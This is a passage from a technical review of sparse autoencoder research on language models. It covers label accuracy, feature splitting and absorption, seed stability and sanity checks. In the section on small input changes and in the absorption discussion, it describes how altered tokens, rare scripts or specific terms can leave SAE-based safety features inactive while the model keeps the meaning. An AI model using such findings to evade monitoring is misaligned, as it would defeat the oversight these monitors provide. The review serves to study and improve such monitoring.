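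Two of the other SAEBench tests were unreliable. Targeted Probe Perturbation measures whether switching off the features for one category, such as a profession, affects a classifier for that category but not others. Spurious Correlation Removal measures whether switching off features can remove a bias from a classifier. At some settings, both scores fell as the SAEs received more training, and Chanin recommends against using either test. The most reliable test, sae-probes, measures how well a few features can classify text across 113 datasets, but even this test distinguished poorly between variants of the same design.

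### Features that miss matching text

A label can fit every passage that activates a feature even if the feature does not activate on many similar passages. Detection rarely reveals this problem, because randomly chosen non-activating passages are seldom about the labelled subject. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) tested for the problem directly in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. For each feature, they gave 15 activating passages to GPT-4.1 mini and asked it for ten new texts of the same kind. A feature's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate it.

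The labels were left out of the prompt on purpose. In early trials, including a label made the new texts less likely to activate the feature, apparently because some labels were too general.

The main test used a dictionary of about a million features for Gemma 2 2B. Of the 1,347 features with a label score of at least 0.9, 82 fired on five or fewer of their ten new texts, and 23 of those fired on two or fewer. With so few texts per feature, some of the 82 may have done so badly by chance. A feature that fires on 70 per cent of such texts would fire on five or fewer out of ten about 15 per cent of the time. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the 23.

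People compared the new texts with the original passages, without knowing which were which, to check that they matched. They judged 79 per cent of the generated texts that had failed to activate a feature "indistinguishable" from its activating passages, compared with 83 per cent of passages that did activate it. This is good evidence that the failures came from the features rather than the generated texts.

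Tian and colleagues excluded rare features and features that stopped firing when the passages were shortened, which removed about four fifths of the sample. The results therefore describe the more common and probably simpler features. Average sensitivity was lower in wider dictionaries. Feature absorption would have this effect, because a wider dictionary has more specific features that can fire in place of a general one. If a feature labelled "mathematics" never fires when an algebra feature does, its label is too broad, even though every passage that activates it is about mathematics.

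### One language in two alphabets

A label such as "political leaders" doesn't indicate that the feature might work less well in some languages. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, tested this with Serbian, which people write in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets. Software can convert one to the other letter by letter without changing the language, wording or meaning.

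Karne took 300 professionally translated sentences from news, educational and travel texts. Each appeared in English, Russian, Serbian Latin and Serbian Cyrillic, along with a paraphrase and an unrelated sentence of similar length. Claude wrote the paraphrases, and native speakers checked and corrected them. Karne then recorded which features were active on the last token of each text, using dictionaries of 16,384 features for every layer of Gemma 3 27B.

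Many of the features seemed to follow meaning. The features active on an English sentence and on its Russian paraphrase had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.39, even though the two sentences differ in language, script and wording. The similarity was 0.13 for an English sentence and an unrelated Russian one, 0.63 for an English sentence and its English paraphrase, and 0.73 for the two Serbian versions of a sentence.

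Karne tested the labels on features that fired on both the English original and the Russian paraphrase of a sentence. The labels came from Neuronpedia and had been written by Claude Sonnet. Karne kept only those that described a subject or meaning rather than spelling, formatting or a particular language. If such a label is right, the feature should fire on every version of the sentence. The table shows how often features failed to do so.

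| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian Latin | Serbian Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

At layer 53, the features missed the meaning in 30.1 per cent of Serbian cases, averaged over the two scripts, about four times the rate for English paraphrases. This ratio overstates the difference between the languages because Karne chose features that fired on both an English and a Russian version of the same sentence, which gave those two languages an advantage.

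The comparison between the Serbian scripts is fairer, because neither was used to choose the features. Their miss rates were almost equal at layer 16, but at layer 53 the rate for Cyrillic was 1.35 times that for Latin. A difference in meaning can't explain this. Karne suggests that the features work best on the kinds of text most common in the model's training data, and Serbian Cyrillic is rare on the web. The same problem could affect safety features, such as the trafficking feature in Qwen2.5 3B that did not fire on a request in Hindi.

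Not every miss was a failure to recognise the labelled concept in Serbian. Karne read a sample of 60 misses and judged that in 92 per cent of them the label was at least partly right for the feature's strongest passages, but that in only 58 per cent was the labelled concept at least partly present in the missed sentence. One feature, labelled "diseases and conditions", clearly failed when it missed a sentence about infectious diseases in Serbian Latin. Another, labelled "emergency preparedness", missed a sentence in Serbian Cyrillic about negotiators and prisoners' demands. It had fired on the English and Russian versions of that sentence, so it must respond to something that its label leaves out.

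Karne did this check alone and knew the layer and script of each case. The label tests also cover only Gemma models and three languages, two of them closely related. In some cases, a more general feature may have fired in place of the missing one, so a miss does not prove the model failed to represent the meaning.

### Small changes to the input

Replacing one word with an ordinary synonym can change which features fire. In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025; not the Li group that studied lobes) tested this in two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3 8B. About 30 per cent of the active features were no longer active after the replacement. The individual features they tracked, which had the highest or lowest activations, did not switch on or off, so weaker active features probably account for most of the change.

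Changes designed to mislead the SAE had much larger effects. A single altered token could replace most of the active features and could switch off many individual features, including some with clear labels. Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the model's activation vectors to detect the general subject, such as whether a request was harmful. These classifiers worked almost as well after the changes, so the model had mostly kept the information that the SAE features no longer showed.

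These results matter most for monitoring. If someone has a reason to hide what a text is about, an inactive safety feature is weak evidence that the text is harmless. Deliberate evasion isn't a concern in a study of ordinary text, but the synonym result means that a list of all active features still depends partly on word choice.

### Bad labels or bad features?

Better labelling helps only if the feature has a pattern to describe. Kim and colleagues asked three interpretability researchers to use their DECODE tool to diagnose all 16,384 features in a dictionary for layer 31 of Gemma 2 9B. The researchers sorted the features into five categories: well-explained features, features with either of two kinds of incomplete label, noisy features with no coherent pattern, and pairs of features that divide a concept arbitrarily.

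Each researcher classed between 45 and 51 per cent of the features as well explained and between 43 and 46 per cent as noisy. Incomplete labels were much less common. If these classifications are right, rewriting the labels would help only a small part of the dictionary. But Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the noisy category may include features that respond to several distinct things, or whose effect on the output is easier to describe than the input that activates them.

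Arbitrary splits were rare, but they are hard to notice in a list of labels because each label can look accurate on its own. For example, one feature fires on words that start with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not on "state", which has its own feature.

The shares are rough estimates. Each researcher gave a final category to only about 100 features, and a classifier trained on their choices sorted the rest. To check the results, one of the paper's authors worked with Claude Opus 4.8 to categorise the 233 features that at least one researcher had sorted by hand. The researchers' choices scored 0.60 to 0.65 on a measure of accuracy that gives each category equal weight and has a maximum of 1, while the classifier's scored only 0.23 to 0.29. The 233 features included many difficult cases, so the classifier may have done better on the rest of the dictionary.

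Kim and colleagues also tried sorting the features by their scores alone. This approach put 58 per cent of the noisy features in the well-explained category and correctly identified only 10 per cent as noisy, compared with 67 to 87 per cent when the researchers used their own judgement. Keeping only features with good label scores, as many studies do, may therefore leave many noisy features in the sample.

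### How errors grow in small clusters

Suppose a dictionary has 1,000 features, of which 20 concern safety. A sorting model puts 16 of the 20 in its safety cluster, along with 3 per cent of the other 980, or about 29 features. It has sorted 97 per cent of the features correctly, but only 16 of the 45 features in its safety cluster, or 36 per cent, belong there.

The share of a cluster that belongs there is

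rb / [rb + f(1 − b)]

Here b is the cluster's true share of the dictionary, r is the share of its features that the model finds, and f is the share of other features that it wrongly adds. With the same values of r and f, larger clusters are much more accurate:

| Features that belong | Correctly found | Wrongly added | Cluster size | Share that belongs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16 | 29 | 45 | 36% |
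| 100 | 80 | 27 | 107 | 75% |
| 300 | 240 | 21 | 261 | 92% |

The errors can come from the sorting or from wrong labels, such as "references to killing" for a shell command.

These errors also affect comparisons. Suppose safety features make up 2 per cent of the dictionary but 4 per cent of the features that fine-tuning changed. With the error rates above, the sorting model would label 4.5 per cent of the dictionary and 6.1 per cent of the changed features as safety features, so a doubling would look like an increase of about a third.

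Different error rates in the two groups can create an apparent difference where none exists. If the changed features have vaguer labels, the model might wrongly add 6 per cent of them instead of 3. The measured share of safety features among the changed features would then be 7.5 per cent even if the true share were still 2 per cent, and the researcher might conclude that fine-tuning had targeted safety features.

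Karne's study shows that the choice of labelling model can change a category's size. Claude Sonnet and Gemini Flash Lite labelled almost the same set of features, and a single Claude model then sorted both sets of labels. At layer 53, it classified 45 per cent of Sonnet's labels as describing something other than pure content, such as spelling or formatting, but only 30 per cent of Gemini's. At layer 31, the shares were nearly equal. A comparison between the two layers would therefore also depend on which model wrote the labels.

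Few studies report how well people agree with a sorting model, or with each other, about a feature's category. The graduate students who checked GPT-4's sorting of GPT-2 XL features agreed with it least often on the "other" category. In the DECODE study, pairs of researchers agreed with a Cohen's kappa of 0.48 to 0.66, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They were sorting features into categories of failure, so agreement on subjects such as code or safety could be higher. The kappa values also come from only 33 features that more than one researcher had sorted by hand.

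### Checks and the failures they catch

Researchers can catch many of these problems before drawing conclusions from a cluster.

- **Score each label on several random draws of passages.** This catches scores that depend on luck. Van der Ben and colleagues recommend caution if the ICC is below 0.5, or if the overlap between the best features in different draws is less than twice what chance would give.
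- **Test labels on similar features' text.** This catches labels that are too broad. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the harder tests use passages that do not activate the feature but do activate another with a similar decoder direction. Two models also score each other's labels, so neither one marks its own work.
- **Fix the labels before testing, and count the failures.** This catches labels that fit only the passages used to write them, and averages that look good because someone dropped the bad cases. In *Beyond Token Scale* (2026), the scoring model judges fixed labels on new documents without knowing which method produced the feature or how strongly it fired. All 1,000 sampled features count towards the average, including those whose labels match no activating text.
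- **Write new text that fits the label, and translate or reword it.** This catches features that respond to only part of the labelled concept, or only in some languages. People should check a sample of the new text, because a feature may stay silent simply because the text doesn't fit.
- **Label and sort the features again with different models.** This catches clusters whose size depends on the choice of model. If the main result changes, the researcher should report both versions.
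- **Mix the selected features with random ones before sorting.** This catches a sorting model that favours the expected answer, and it also gives an estimate of the base rate.
- **Read the activating passages for every feature in a small cluster.** This catches features that don't belong. Checking the 233 features in the DECODE study took about eight hours, or two minutes each, so the invented safety cluster of 45 would take about an hour and a half.
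- **Read a random sample of features outside the cluster.** This catches features that the sorting model missed, but it works poorly for rare ones. In the invented example, only four of the 955 features outside the safety cluster belong in it, so a random sample of 200 would probably contain just one or none. Searching the passages for relevant words would find missed features faster, although it would not show how many remain.

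## Would another sparse autoencoder find the same features?

Training a second SAE on the same language model could produce a different cluster, even if a researcher had checked every label in the first one by hand. Training starts from random weights, and the researcher also chooses the dictionary width, the L0 and the amount of training text. If the features depend on these choices, so does the number of features in each cluster.

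Suppose one dictionary has a single feature for refusals, while another has separate features for refusing medical, legal and violent requests. If fine-tuning makes the model refuse more often, a researcher might count one changed safety feature with the first dictionary and three with the second, even though the change to the model is the same.

### Feature splitting

In feature splitting, one feature in a small dictionary appears as several narrower ones in a larger dictionary. Bricken and colleagues found a feature for base64, a way of encoding data as text, that split into three in a larger dictionary. One fired on letters, one on digits and one on ordinary text encoded in base64. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar split in a dictionary of 16,384 features for Gemma 2 2B, where one feature fires on tokens that start with a lowercase "l"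 and another on those that start with a capital "L".

Splits like these do little harm if the aim is to understand single features, because both halves are easy to recognise. They matter more for counts, because subjects may split at different rates as a dictionary gets wider. That would change each subject's share of the dictionary and could help explain why Chopra's Collateral share varied with width.

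### Feature absorption

In feature absorption, a specific feature fires in place of a general one. Suppose an SAE has a feature for tokens that start with S and another for the word "snake". Both should fire on "snake". After absorption, only the snake feature fires, and its decoder direction includes the direction for "starts with S".

This lowers the loss. Let s and k be perpendicular unit vectors for "starts with S" and "snake". If both concepts are present at strength 1, the activation vector for "snake" is s + k. The table compares two dictionaries on this word.

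| | Separate features | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of the "starts with S" feature | s | s |
| Direction of the snake feature | k | (s + k) / √2 |
| Activations on "snake" | 1 and 1 | 0 and 1.41 |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |
| Number of active features | 2 | 1 |
| Sum of activations | 2 | 1.41 |

Both dictionaries rebuild the vector perfectly, so they differ only in their sparsity penalty. Absorption reduces an L1 penalty from 2λ to 1.41λ, and a penalty on the number of active features from 2λ to λ. A TopK SAE has no such penalty, but absorption frees one of its K places for a feature that can reduce the error elsewhere. Other words that start with S are unaffected.

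Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C²R*, give a more general argument. If the general concept has strength z₁, the specific one has strength z₂, and the specific feature takes over a share α of the general feature's role, the sum of the activations is

(1 − α)z₁ + √[(αz₁)² + z₂²]

This falls steadily as α goes from 0 to 1. Training can therefore reach full absorption through small changes that each lower the loss.

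Chanin and colleagues found absorption in a layer 3 dictionary for Gemma 2 2B. Feature 6510 fires on most tokens that start with S but not on "short". Feature 1085, which fires on variants of "short", is active instead. Feature 1085 aligns with the model's "starts with S" direction only about a fifth as well as feature 6510 does, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount of that direction.

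To check that the model used this contribution, Chanin and colleagues prompted it for the first letter of "short". Switching off feature 1085 greatly weakened the model's preference for S. After they removed the "starts with S" component from the feature's direction, switching off the feature no longer had a significant effect.

They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and found more in wider and sparser dictionaries. They measured it only for first letters, but the argument from the loss applies whenever one concept always accompanies another. For example, a feature for questions about weapons could fail to activate on questions about a particular nerve agent if the dictionary has a separate feature for that agent. Someone monitoring only the general feature would miss those questions.

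### What happens when L0 is wrong

If an SAE can activate fewer features than there are concepts present, it can reduce its error by mixing concepts that often occur together. Suppose that 70 per cent of texts about beaches also mention sand, that both concepts have strength 1 and lie at right angles, and that only one feature can be active. A feature that represents only beaches has an average squared error of 0.7, because it omits the sand in 70 per cent of the texts. A feature that adds 0.7 units of sand to each unit of beach has an error of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7², or 0.21. The second feature has a lower error, but it no longer represents only beaches.

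*Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) tested this on artificial data with known concepts. In one experiment, an average of two out of five concepts were present at a time. An SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five correctly. Another SAE started from the correct solution but had its L0 set to 1.8, and training moved it away. One concept tended to occur with each of the other four, and the features for those four all included part of its direction. When that concept instead tended not to occur with the others, the four features included a negative amount of its direction.

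A larger experiment used 50 concepts, with an average of 11 present. An L0 of 5 corrupted every feature. An L0 of 18 also caused mixing, but many features were still correct. With an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a reconstruction error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an SAE built from the correct directions, so choosing between them by reconstruction error would mean rejecting the correct one.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest choosing the L0 at which decoder directions are least alike, because mixing the same concepts into many features makes their directions more similar. In their artificial data, the average absolute cosine similarity between decoder directions was lowest at the correct L0. In Gemma 2 2B, the L0 chosen this way coincided with the best results on a test of whether a few features can classify text. They conclude that most commonly used SAEs have an L0 that is too low.

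### Same data, different seed

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same text in the same order, changing only the random seed for the initial weights. They paired the features of two SAEs to maximize the average cosine similarity, once using the encoder weights and once using the decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each case.

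By this standard, two SAEs for Llama 3 8B, each with about 131,000 features, shared only 30 per cent of them. Two SAEs for the much smaller Pythia 160M, each with about 32,000 features, shared 42 per cent. Among nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35 per cent of the features in each appeared in none of the other eight.

Features without a partner had lower label scores on average, but some had very good labels. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label had a detection score of 0.87. The most similar feature in the other SAE had a similarity of about 0.1, and its label described characters inside longer, often non-English words. A high label score therefore doesn't show that another training run would find the feature.

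Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs for one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. They counted a feature as reappearing if any feature in another SAE had a decoder direction with a cosine of at least 0.7 to its own. The average feature reappeared in about 75 per cent of the other runs. The researchers called features stable if they reappeared in at least 95 per cent of runs, and unstable if they reappeared in at most 5 per cent. The shares depended on the SAE's design:

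| Design | L0 | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with an L1 penalty | 62 | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK, trained for several values of K at once | 64 | 88% | 72% | 3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88% | 62% | 3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89% | 52% | 10% |

Raising K in the TopK design from 32 to 80 increased the share of unstable features from 5 to 12 per cent. Paulo and Belrose also found less agreement at higher K. Raising L0 to reduce absorption and mixing may therefore make the features depend more on the seed. Agreement between seeds does not prove that the features are correct. A feature that combines two concepts can lower the loss in every run, so two SAEs can both learn it.

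Unstable features contribute less to the reconstruction than stable ones. They also fire less often, on 0.18 per cent of tokens on average compared with 0.44 per cent, so Gerasimov and colleagues switched off four unstable features for every stable one. Switching off the stable features still damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more.

The word "substring" also appears in 39 per cent of the labels for unstable features but only 11 per cent of those for stable features, while "phrase" appears in 4 per cent of the labels for unstable features and 32 per cent of those for stable ones. A cluster of features for word fragments would therefore probably vary more between seeds than one for phrases. The number of features in a cluster could still stay about the same if each run found other features on the same subject in place of the missing ones. A researcher could check this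 by sorting the labels from several seeds into clusters with the same prompt.

Separate training runs can capture the same information with different features, just as the points in a plane can be described with one pair of axes or a rotated pair. Gerasimov and colleagues made artificial data with 80 concepts spread through a 32-dimensional space and 20 more confined to a single plane within it. The features for the 80 reappeared in nearly every run, while those for the 20 reappeared in only about a quarter of runs. In GPT-2, the unstable features differed between runs but covered a similar space. This fits the same explanation, though the researchers say that explanation may not account for every unstable feature.

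### Different widths and amounts of training

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) compares SAEs of different widths by adding features from a larger SAE to a smaller one. Better reconstruction means the smaller SAE lacked the information in the added feature, while worse reconstruction means the feature duplicates information the smaller SAE already had. In GPT-2 small, 657 of the features in a 1,536-feature SAE, including one for the phrase "make sure", had no close match in a 768-feature SAE.

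Larger dictionaries can also merge concepts. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can use six features, one for each colour and each shape, so two fire on a blue square. A larger one can have a feature for each of the nine combinations, so only one fires. The larger SAE is sparser on every input but has no feature for blue or for squares.

To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of a GPT-2 dictionary with 49,152 features. The second SAE represented each direction as a sum of about four simpler directions from a set of 2,304. The feature for Albert Einstein broke down into directions for science, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words that start with a capital E. Given descriptions of a feature's parts, GPT-4o mini could pick the right feature out of five 73 per cent of the time,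 compared with 20 per cent for guessing. The parts closely resembled the features of an ordinary SAE with about 3,000 features.

This makes clusters depend on dictionary size. A small dictionary might have a Germany feature that belongs in a geography cluster, while a larger one might include part of that direction in an Einstein feature that a sorting model puts in a science cluster. But the second SAE doesn't show that the language model itself represents Einstein as a combination of these parts. It explained only 55 per cent of the variance in the decoder directions, and it was also trained to be sparse, so it may have merged or split concepts for the same reasons as the first.

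Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, varied the amount of training text instead. They trained SAEs on 5, 25 or 50 million tokens and compared them with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. Even with 5 million tokens, the reconstructions were close to the reference and several other benchmark scores changed little, but the features were much less similar. The table shows the share of features in Gemma 2 2B that matched the reference under Paulo and Belrose's standard.

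| Training tokens | BatchTopK | ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2% | 28% |
| 25 million | 17% | 41% |
| 50 million | 29% | 47% |

BatchTopK is a version of TopK that limits the average number of active features over a batch of tokens, so the number can vary from one token to the next.

Many features had a recognisable partner long before they met the standard. After 5 million tokens, the encoder and decoder pairings gave the same partner for 67 per cent of BatchTopK features. But partners can have very different labels. In one ReLU pair with a similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, the label after 5 million tokens was about medical topics, particularly cancer, and the label after 500 million was about mathematics, code and formatting. A sorting model would put the two in different clusters.

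The figures may overstate the agreement, because the SAEs seem to have started from the same random weights. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues describe, both features have the same index number, which would otherwise be very unlikely in dictionaries of at least 16,384 features. More training does not remove all the disagreement between seeds. In Gerasimov and colleagues' main experiment, the share of unstable features levelled off at about 8 per cent after 10 billion tokens.

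### A theory of atomic features

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) argue that a model has a definite set of basic features, or atoms, and that larger SAEs recover more of them. They assume that the model builds every activation vector from at most K atoms out of a very large set, and that small groups of atoms are different enough to tell apart. If the atoms also occur in rich enough combinations, the atomic dictionary is unique in the sense that any smaller dictionary describing every vector exactly must sometimes use at least twice as many features at once.

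They give the example of someone who sees a tree beside a pavement every day. A single word for the pair would be convenient, but to describe a tree on its own, the person would have to combine it with another word meaning "no pavement". Separate words for "tree" and "pavement" work better once the person sees the two apart often enough.

Real SAEs have too few features to include every atom. The researchers prove that a well-trained dictionary of m features should still recover atom i if

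pᵢ ≥ C × T(m)

Here pᵢ is how often atom i occurs, T(m) is the sum of the frequencies of all atoms less common than the m-th, and C is a constant. As m grows, T(m) shrinks, so the dictionary recovers more of the common atoms. This holds only if L0 is suitable and no two atoms always occur together. A separate theorem covers hierarchies, in which a specific atom occurs only with a more general one.

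The guarantee is weak. If the frequency of the i-th most common atom is proportional to 1/i², the number of atoms guaranteed to be recovered grows only with the square root of the dictionary's width, m, so a dictionary 100 times wider is sure to recover only about ten times as many. In simulations, SAEs recovered far more atoms than the guaranteed number.

Peng and colleagues tested three predictions on SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features, using two embedding models, gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b.

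- **Features in a small SAE should reappear in every larger one.** About 73 per cent of the directions in a Gemini dictionary of 4,096 features had a match in all five larger dictionaries, as did 69 per cent for Nemotron.
- **SAEs trained on different data should share features.** Pairs of dictionaries with 16,384 features shared 26 to 59 per cent of their directions. Principal component analysis, an older way of finding the main directions in data, gave at most 15 per cent and usually about 1 per cent.
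- **Large enough SAEs should recover both general and specific features.** The researchers looked for features that matched known categories of word beginnings, places and species. On average, the best matches at every level of these hierarchies came from dictionaries of about 65,000 or 131,000 features.

Under the third prediction, a general feature lost through splitting should eventually return. The researchers found an example in the Gemini model. The table shows how often the main feature for words starting with "a" fired on words with four different beginnings.

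| Dictionary width | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

In the middle dictionary, separate features for "ab", "ap" and "as" fired on most of those words in place of the general one. The largest dictionary also had specific features, but the general feature again fired on nearly all the words.

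Peng and colleagues explain the pattern with a family of three atoms: pet, dog and cat. If the dictionary has room for only one feature, it learns a mixture that fires on all pets. With room for two, it learns "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", and no feature fires on every pet. With room for three, it can learn each atom separately.

But these SAEs differed in L0, the number of features active at a time, as well as in width. The smaller two had an L0 of 32 and the largest 128. When the researchers raised the smaller two to 128, the general feature no longer disappeared at middle widths. They suggest that splitting may come mainly from too low an L0, which fits Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's results.

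The theory could also explain clusters of similar decoder directions. Features for Alcatraz and the Golden Gate Bridge may point in similar directions because each includes the same San Francisco atom. A wide enough SAE with a suitable L0 would give that atom its own feature, and the Alcatraz and bridge features would become less similar. For 22 Gemini features about words starting with "a", the median cosine similarity fell from 0.14 in a dictionary of about 32,000 features to 0.01 in the largest. If language models behave the same way, some clusters of decoder directions could disappear in a better dictionary.

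### How far the findings conflict

The two papers differ more in their conclusions than in their measurements. Peng and colleagues report 26 to 59 per cent agreement between dictionaries trained on different data, a range that includes both of Paulo and Belrose's figures, 30 and 42 per cent. Paulo and Belrose compare their figures with the full agreement expected if SAEs found a model's one true set of features, while Peng and colleagues compare theirs with the near-zero agreement of principal components.

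The result for small dictionaries mostly concerns common features. About 3,000 of the 4,096 features (73 per cent) persisted, which is only 2 per cent of the number in the largest dictionary. The other features in that dictionary could depend heavily on the seed without contradicting this result. The theory guarantees that wider dictionaries recover more atoms, but not that those atoms make up a larger share of the dictionary, so it is compatible with Paulo and Belrose's finding that wider SAEs share a smaller proportion of their features.

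All three studies found that common features tend to be more reproducible, although Paulo and Belrose also saw many common features with no match in the other SAE. The main disagreement is about rare features. Peng and colleagues would expect a larger SAE to recover many of them reliably, while Paulo and Belrose see SAEs as one useful way among several to divide up activation space. Features for narrow safety topics are probably rare in ordinary text, so this disagreement affects safety clusters more than most other clusters.

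The number of features that count as stable also depends on the threshold for a match. Gerasimov and colleagues found fewer in every design as they raised it. Two directions with a cosine of 0.7 are about 46 degrees apart, so only about half of the squared length of one lies along the other. Two such features are clearly related, but they may still fire on different text. Paulo and Belrose required encoder weights to match as well as decoder directions. Peng and colleagues used only decoder directions for their main figures. When they instead required activations to correlate at 0.7 or more, 60 per cent of features persisted for Gemini and 66 per cent for Nemotron.

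It is also unclear whether results from embedding models apply to language models. An embedding summarises a whole text, while a residual-stream vector belongs to one token and includes information that later layers need to predict the next one. Some of that information may not divide into distinct atoms. Twenty concepts lying in a plane, as in Gerasimov and colleagues' artificial data, would violate the theory's assumption that small groups of atoms are easy to tell apart. Peng and colleagues suggest testing residual streams next. A useful test would train autoencoders from several seeds at each width, with a suitable L0, and check whether rare features that vary between seeds at one width become stable at the next.

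### Training methods that reduce splitting and absorption

One remedy is the Matryoshka SAE, which is trained to reconstruct the activation vector from nested groups of features: a small group alone, then a larger group that includes the first, and so on up to the full dictionary. A "starts with S" feature in the smallest group still has to activate on "snake" even if a larger group contains a snake feature, because the smallest group must reconstruct "snake" without that feature.

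Jin and colleagues' method, cross-sample consistency, adds a penalty on pairs of features with similar decoder directions. For each feature i and its nearest neighbour j, the penalty is proportional to

ρ² (‖Zᵢ‖ + ‖Zⱼ‖)

Here ρ is the cosine similarity of their directions, or zero if that is negative, and ‖Zᵢ‖ is the square root of the sum of feature i's squared activations over a batch of tokens.

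This discourages absorption. Suppose a batch has ten words that start with S, one of which is "snake", and every concept has strength 1. The L1 penalty is lower with absorption, because the activations add up to about 10.4, compared with 11 for separate features. In the new penalty, the part in brackets is lower with separate features, at √10 + 1, or about 4.2, than with absorption, at √9 + √2, or about 4.4. The factor ρ² strengthens the effect because it is 0 for separate features, whose directions are at right angles, and 0.5 after absorption.

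Jin and colleagues proved that the part in brackets discourages absorption only under certain conditions, which held for 88 per cent of the absorption pairs they checked. They compared several designs with 65,536 features on Gemma 2 2B. Adding the penalty to a BatchTopK SAE reduced splitting and absorption without making the reconstruction worse. The resulting SAE also had less of both than OrtSAE, which penalises similar decoder directions regardless of how strongly the features fire. The Matryoshka SAE had the least splitting and absorption, but its reconstructions were worse. Jin and colleagues warn that their penalty may suppress distinct features that have moderately similar directions.

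It is hard to tell how much these methods improve an SAE overall. When testing benchmarks, Chanin compared four variants of the Matryoshka SAE, and on several scores each training seed gave a different winner. Those tests did not cover the absorption score, but Jin and colleagues repeated their main comparison with five seeds and the reduction in absorption held up. However, the standard test measures absorption in first-letter features, so the reduction may not carry over to clusters such as safety or persona.

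Gerasimov and colleagues tried to reduce the effect of the seed. They pooled the features from several SAEs, removed near-duplicates and built a new dictionary from the 16,384 that reappeared most often. After brief further training, this dictionary explained almost as much variance as an ordinary SAE and contained far fewer unstable features. However, the method requires training several SAEs to get one dictionary.

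## Do the features reflect what the model computes?

A feature can have an accurate label and reappear in every training run even if the language model never uses it. SAEs learn from activation vectors, which contain patterns from the text as well as the results of the model's processing. Researchers have repeated the usual tests with random weights in the SAE or the language model to see how much of a good score comes from what the model has learned.

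### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs in which some weights stayed at or near their random starting values. If the usual tests measure whether an SAE has found the model's features, these SAEs should do much worse than normal ones. There were three versions:

- **Frozen decoder:** The decoder directions are random and never change. Training can still adjust the encoder, which decides when each feature fires.
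- **Soft-frozen decoder:** Each decoder direction can move, but its cosine similarity with its random starting direction must stay at 0.8 or above.
- **Frozen encoder:** The encoder weights are random and never change. Training can adjust only each feature's threshold and decoder direction.

The main experiments used SAEs with 73,728 features and an L0 of 160 on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. GPT-4o mini labelled 200 features from each SAE, then used the labels to judge which of 100 passages activated each feature. A fully trained BatchTopK SAE scored an average of 0.90, and the soft-frozen version scored 0.88. Random guessing would score 0.5.

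The researchers also tested the features with probing and causal editing. The probing test finds the feature that best separates two kinds of text and measures how accurately it classifies new examples. The causal editing test starts with a fact such as "Paris is in France" and replaces some of the feature activations for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". After a successful edit, the model places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there. The score is the average of how often the intended change succeeds and how often other facts stay the same.

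| BatchTopK SAE | Variance explained | Probing, one feature | Probing, five features | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 85% | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 57% | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 79% | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 48% | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

Fully trained SAEs did significantly better than the baselines of Korznikov and colleagues in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing, across three combinations of model and layer, even with only three training runs for each version. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match trained SAEs, citing baseline scores of 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. The 0.69 comes from the frozen decoder and the 0.73 from the soft-frozen one, and neither version does well on both tests.

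The editing scores should also be compared with a different baseline. An edit that changes nothing scores 0 for the intended change and 1 for leaving other facts alone, which averages 0.5. At layer 19, the fully trained SAEs scored 0.51 and the frozen ones between 0.49 and 0.51. Editing hardly worked with any of the SAEs, so we can learn little about the features from this near tie.

The soft-frozen decoder is only partly random. Its minimum cosine of 0.8 lets each direction rotate by up to 37 degrees from its starting point. A rotated direction can be 0.8 times the starting direction plus 0.6 times a learned direction at right angles to it, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. A feature could therefore have a similarity of about 0.6 with a direction that the model uses. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a full match with any given direction is almost impossible, but a partial match may be enough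 for these tests. When they raised the minimum cosine to 0.95, which leaves at most 0.31 for the learned part, the editing score fell only to 0.68.

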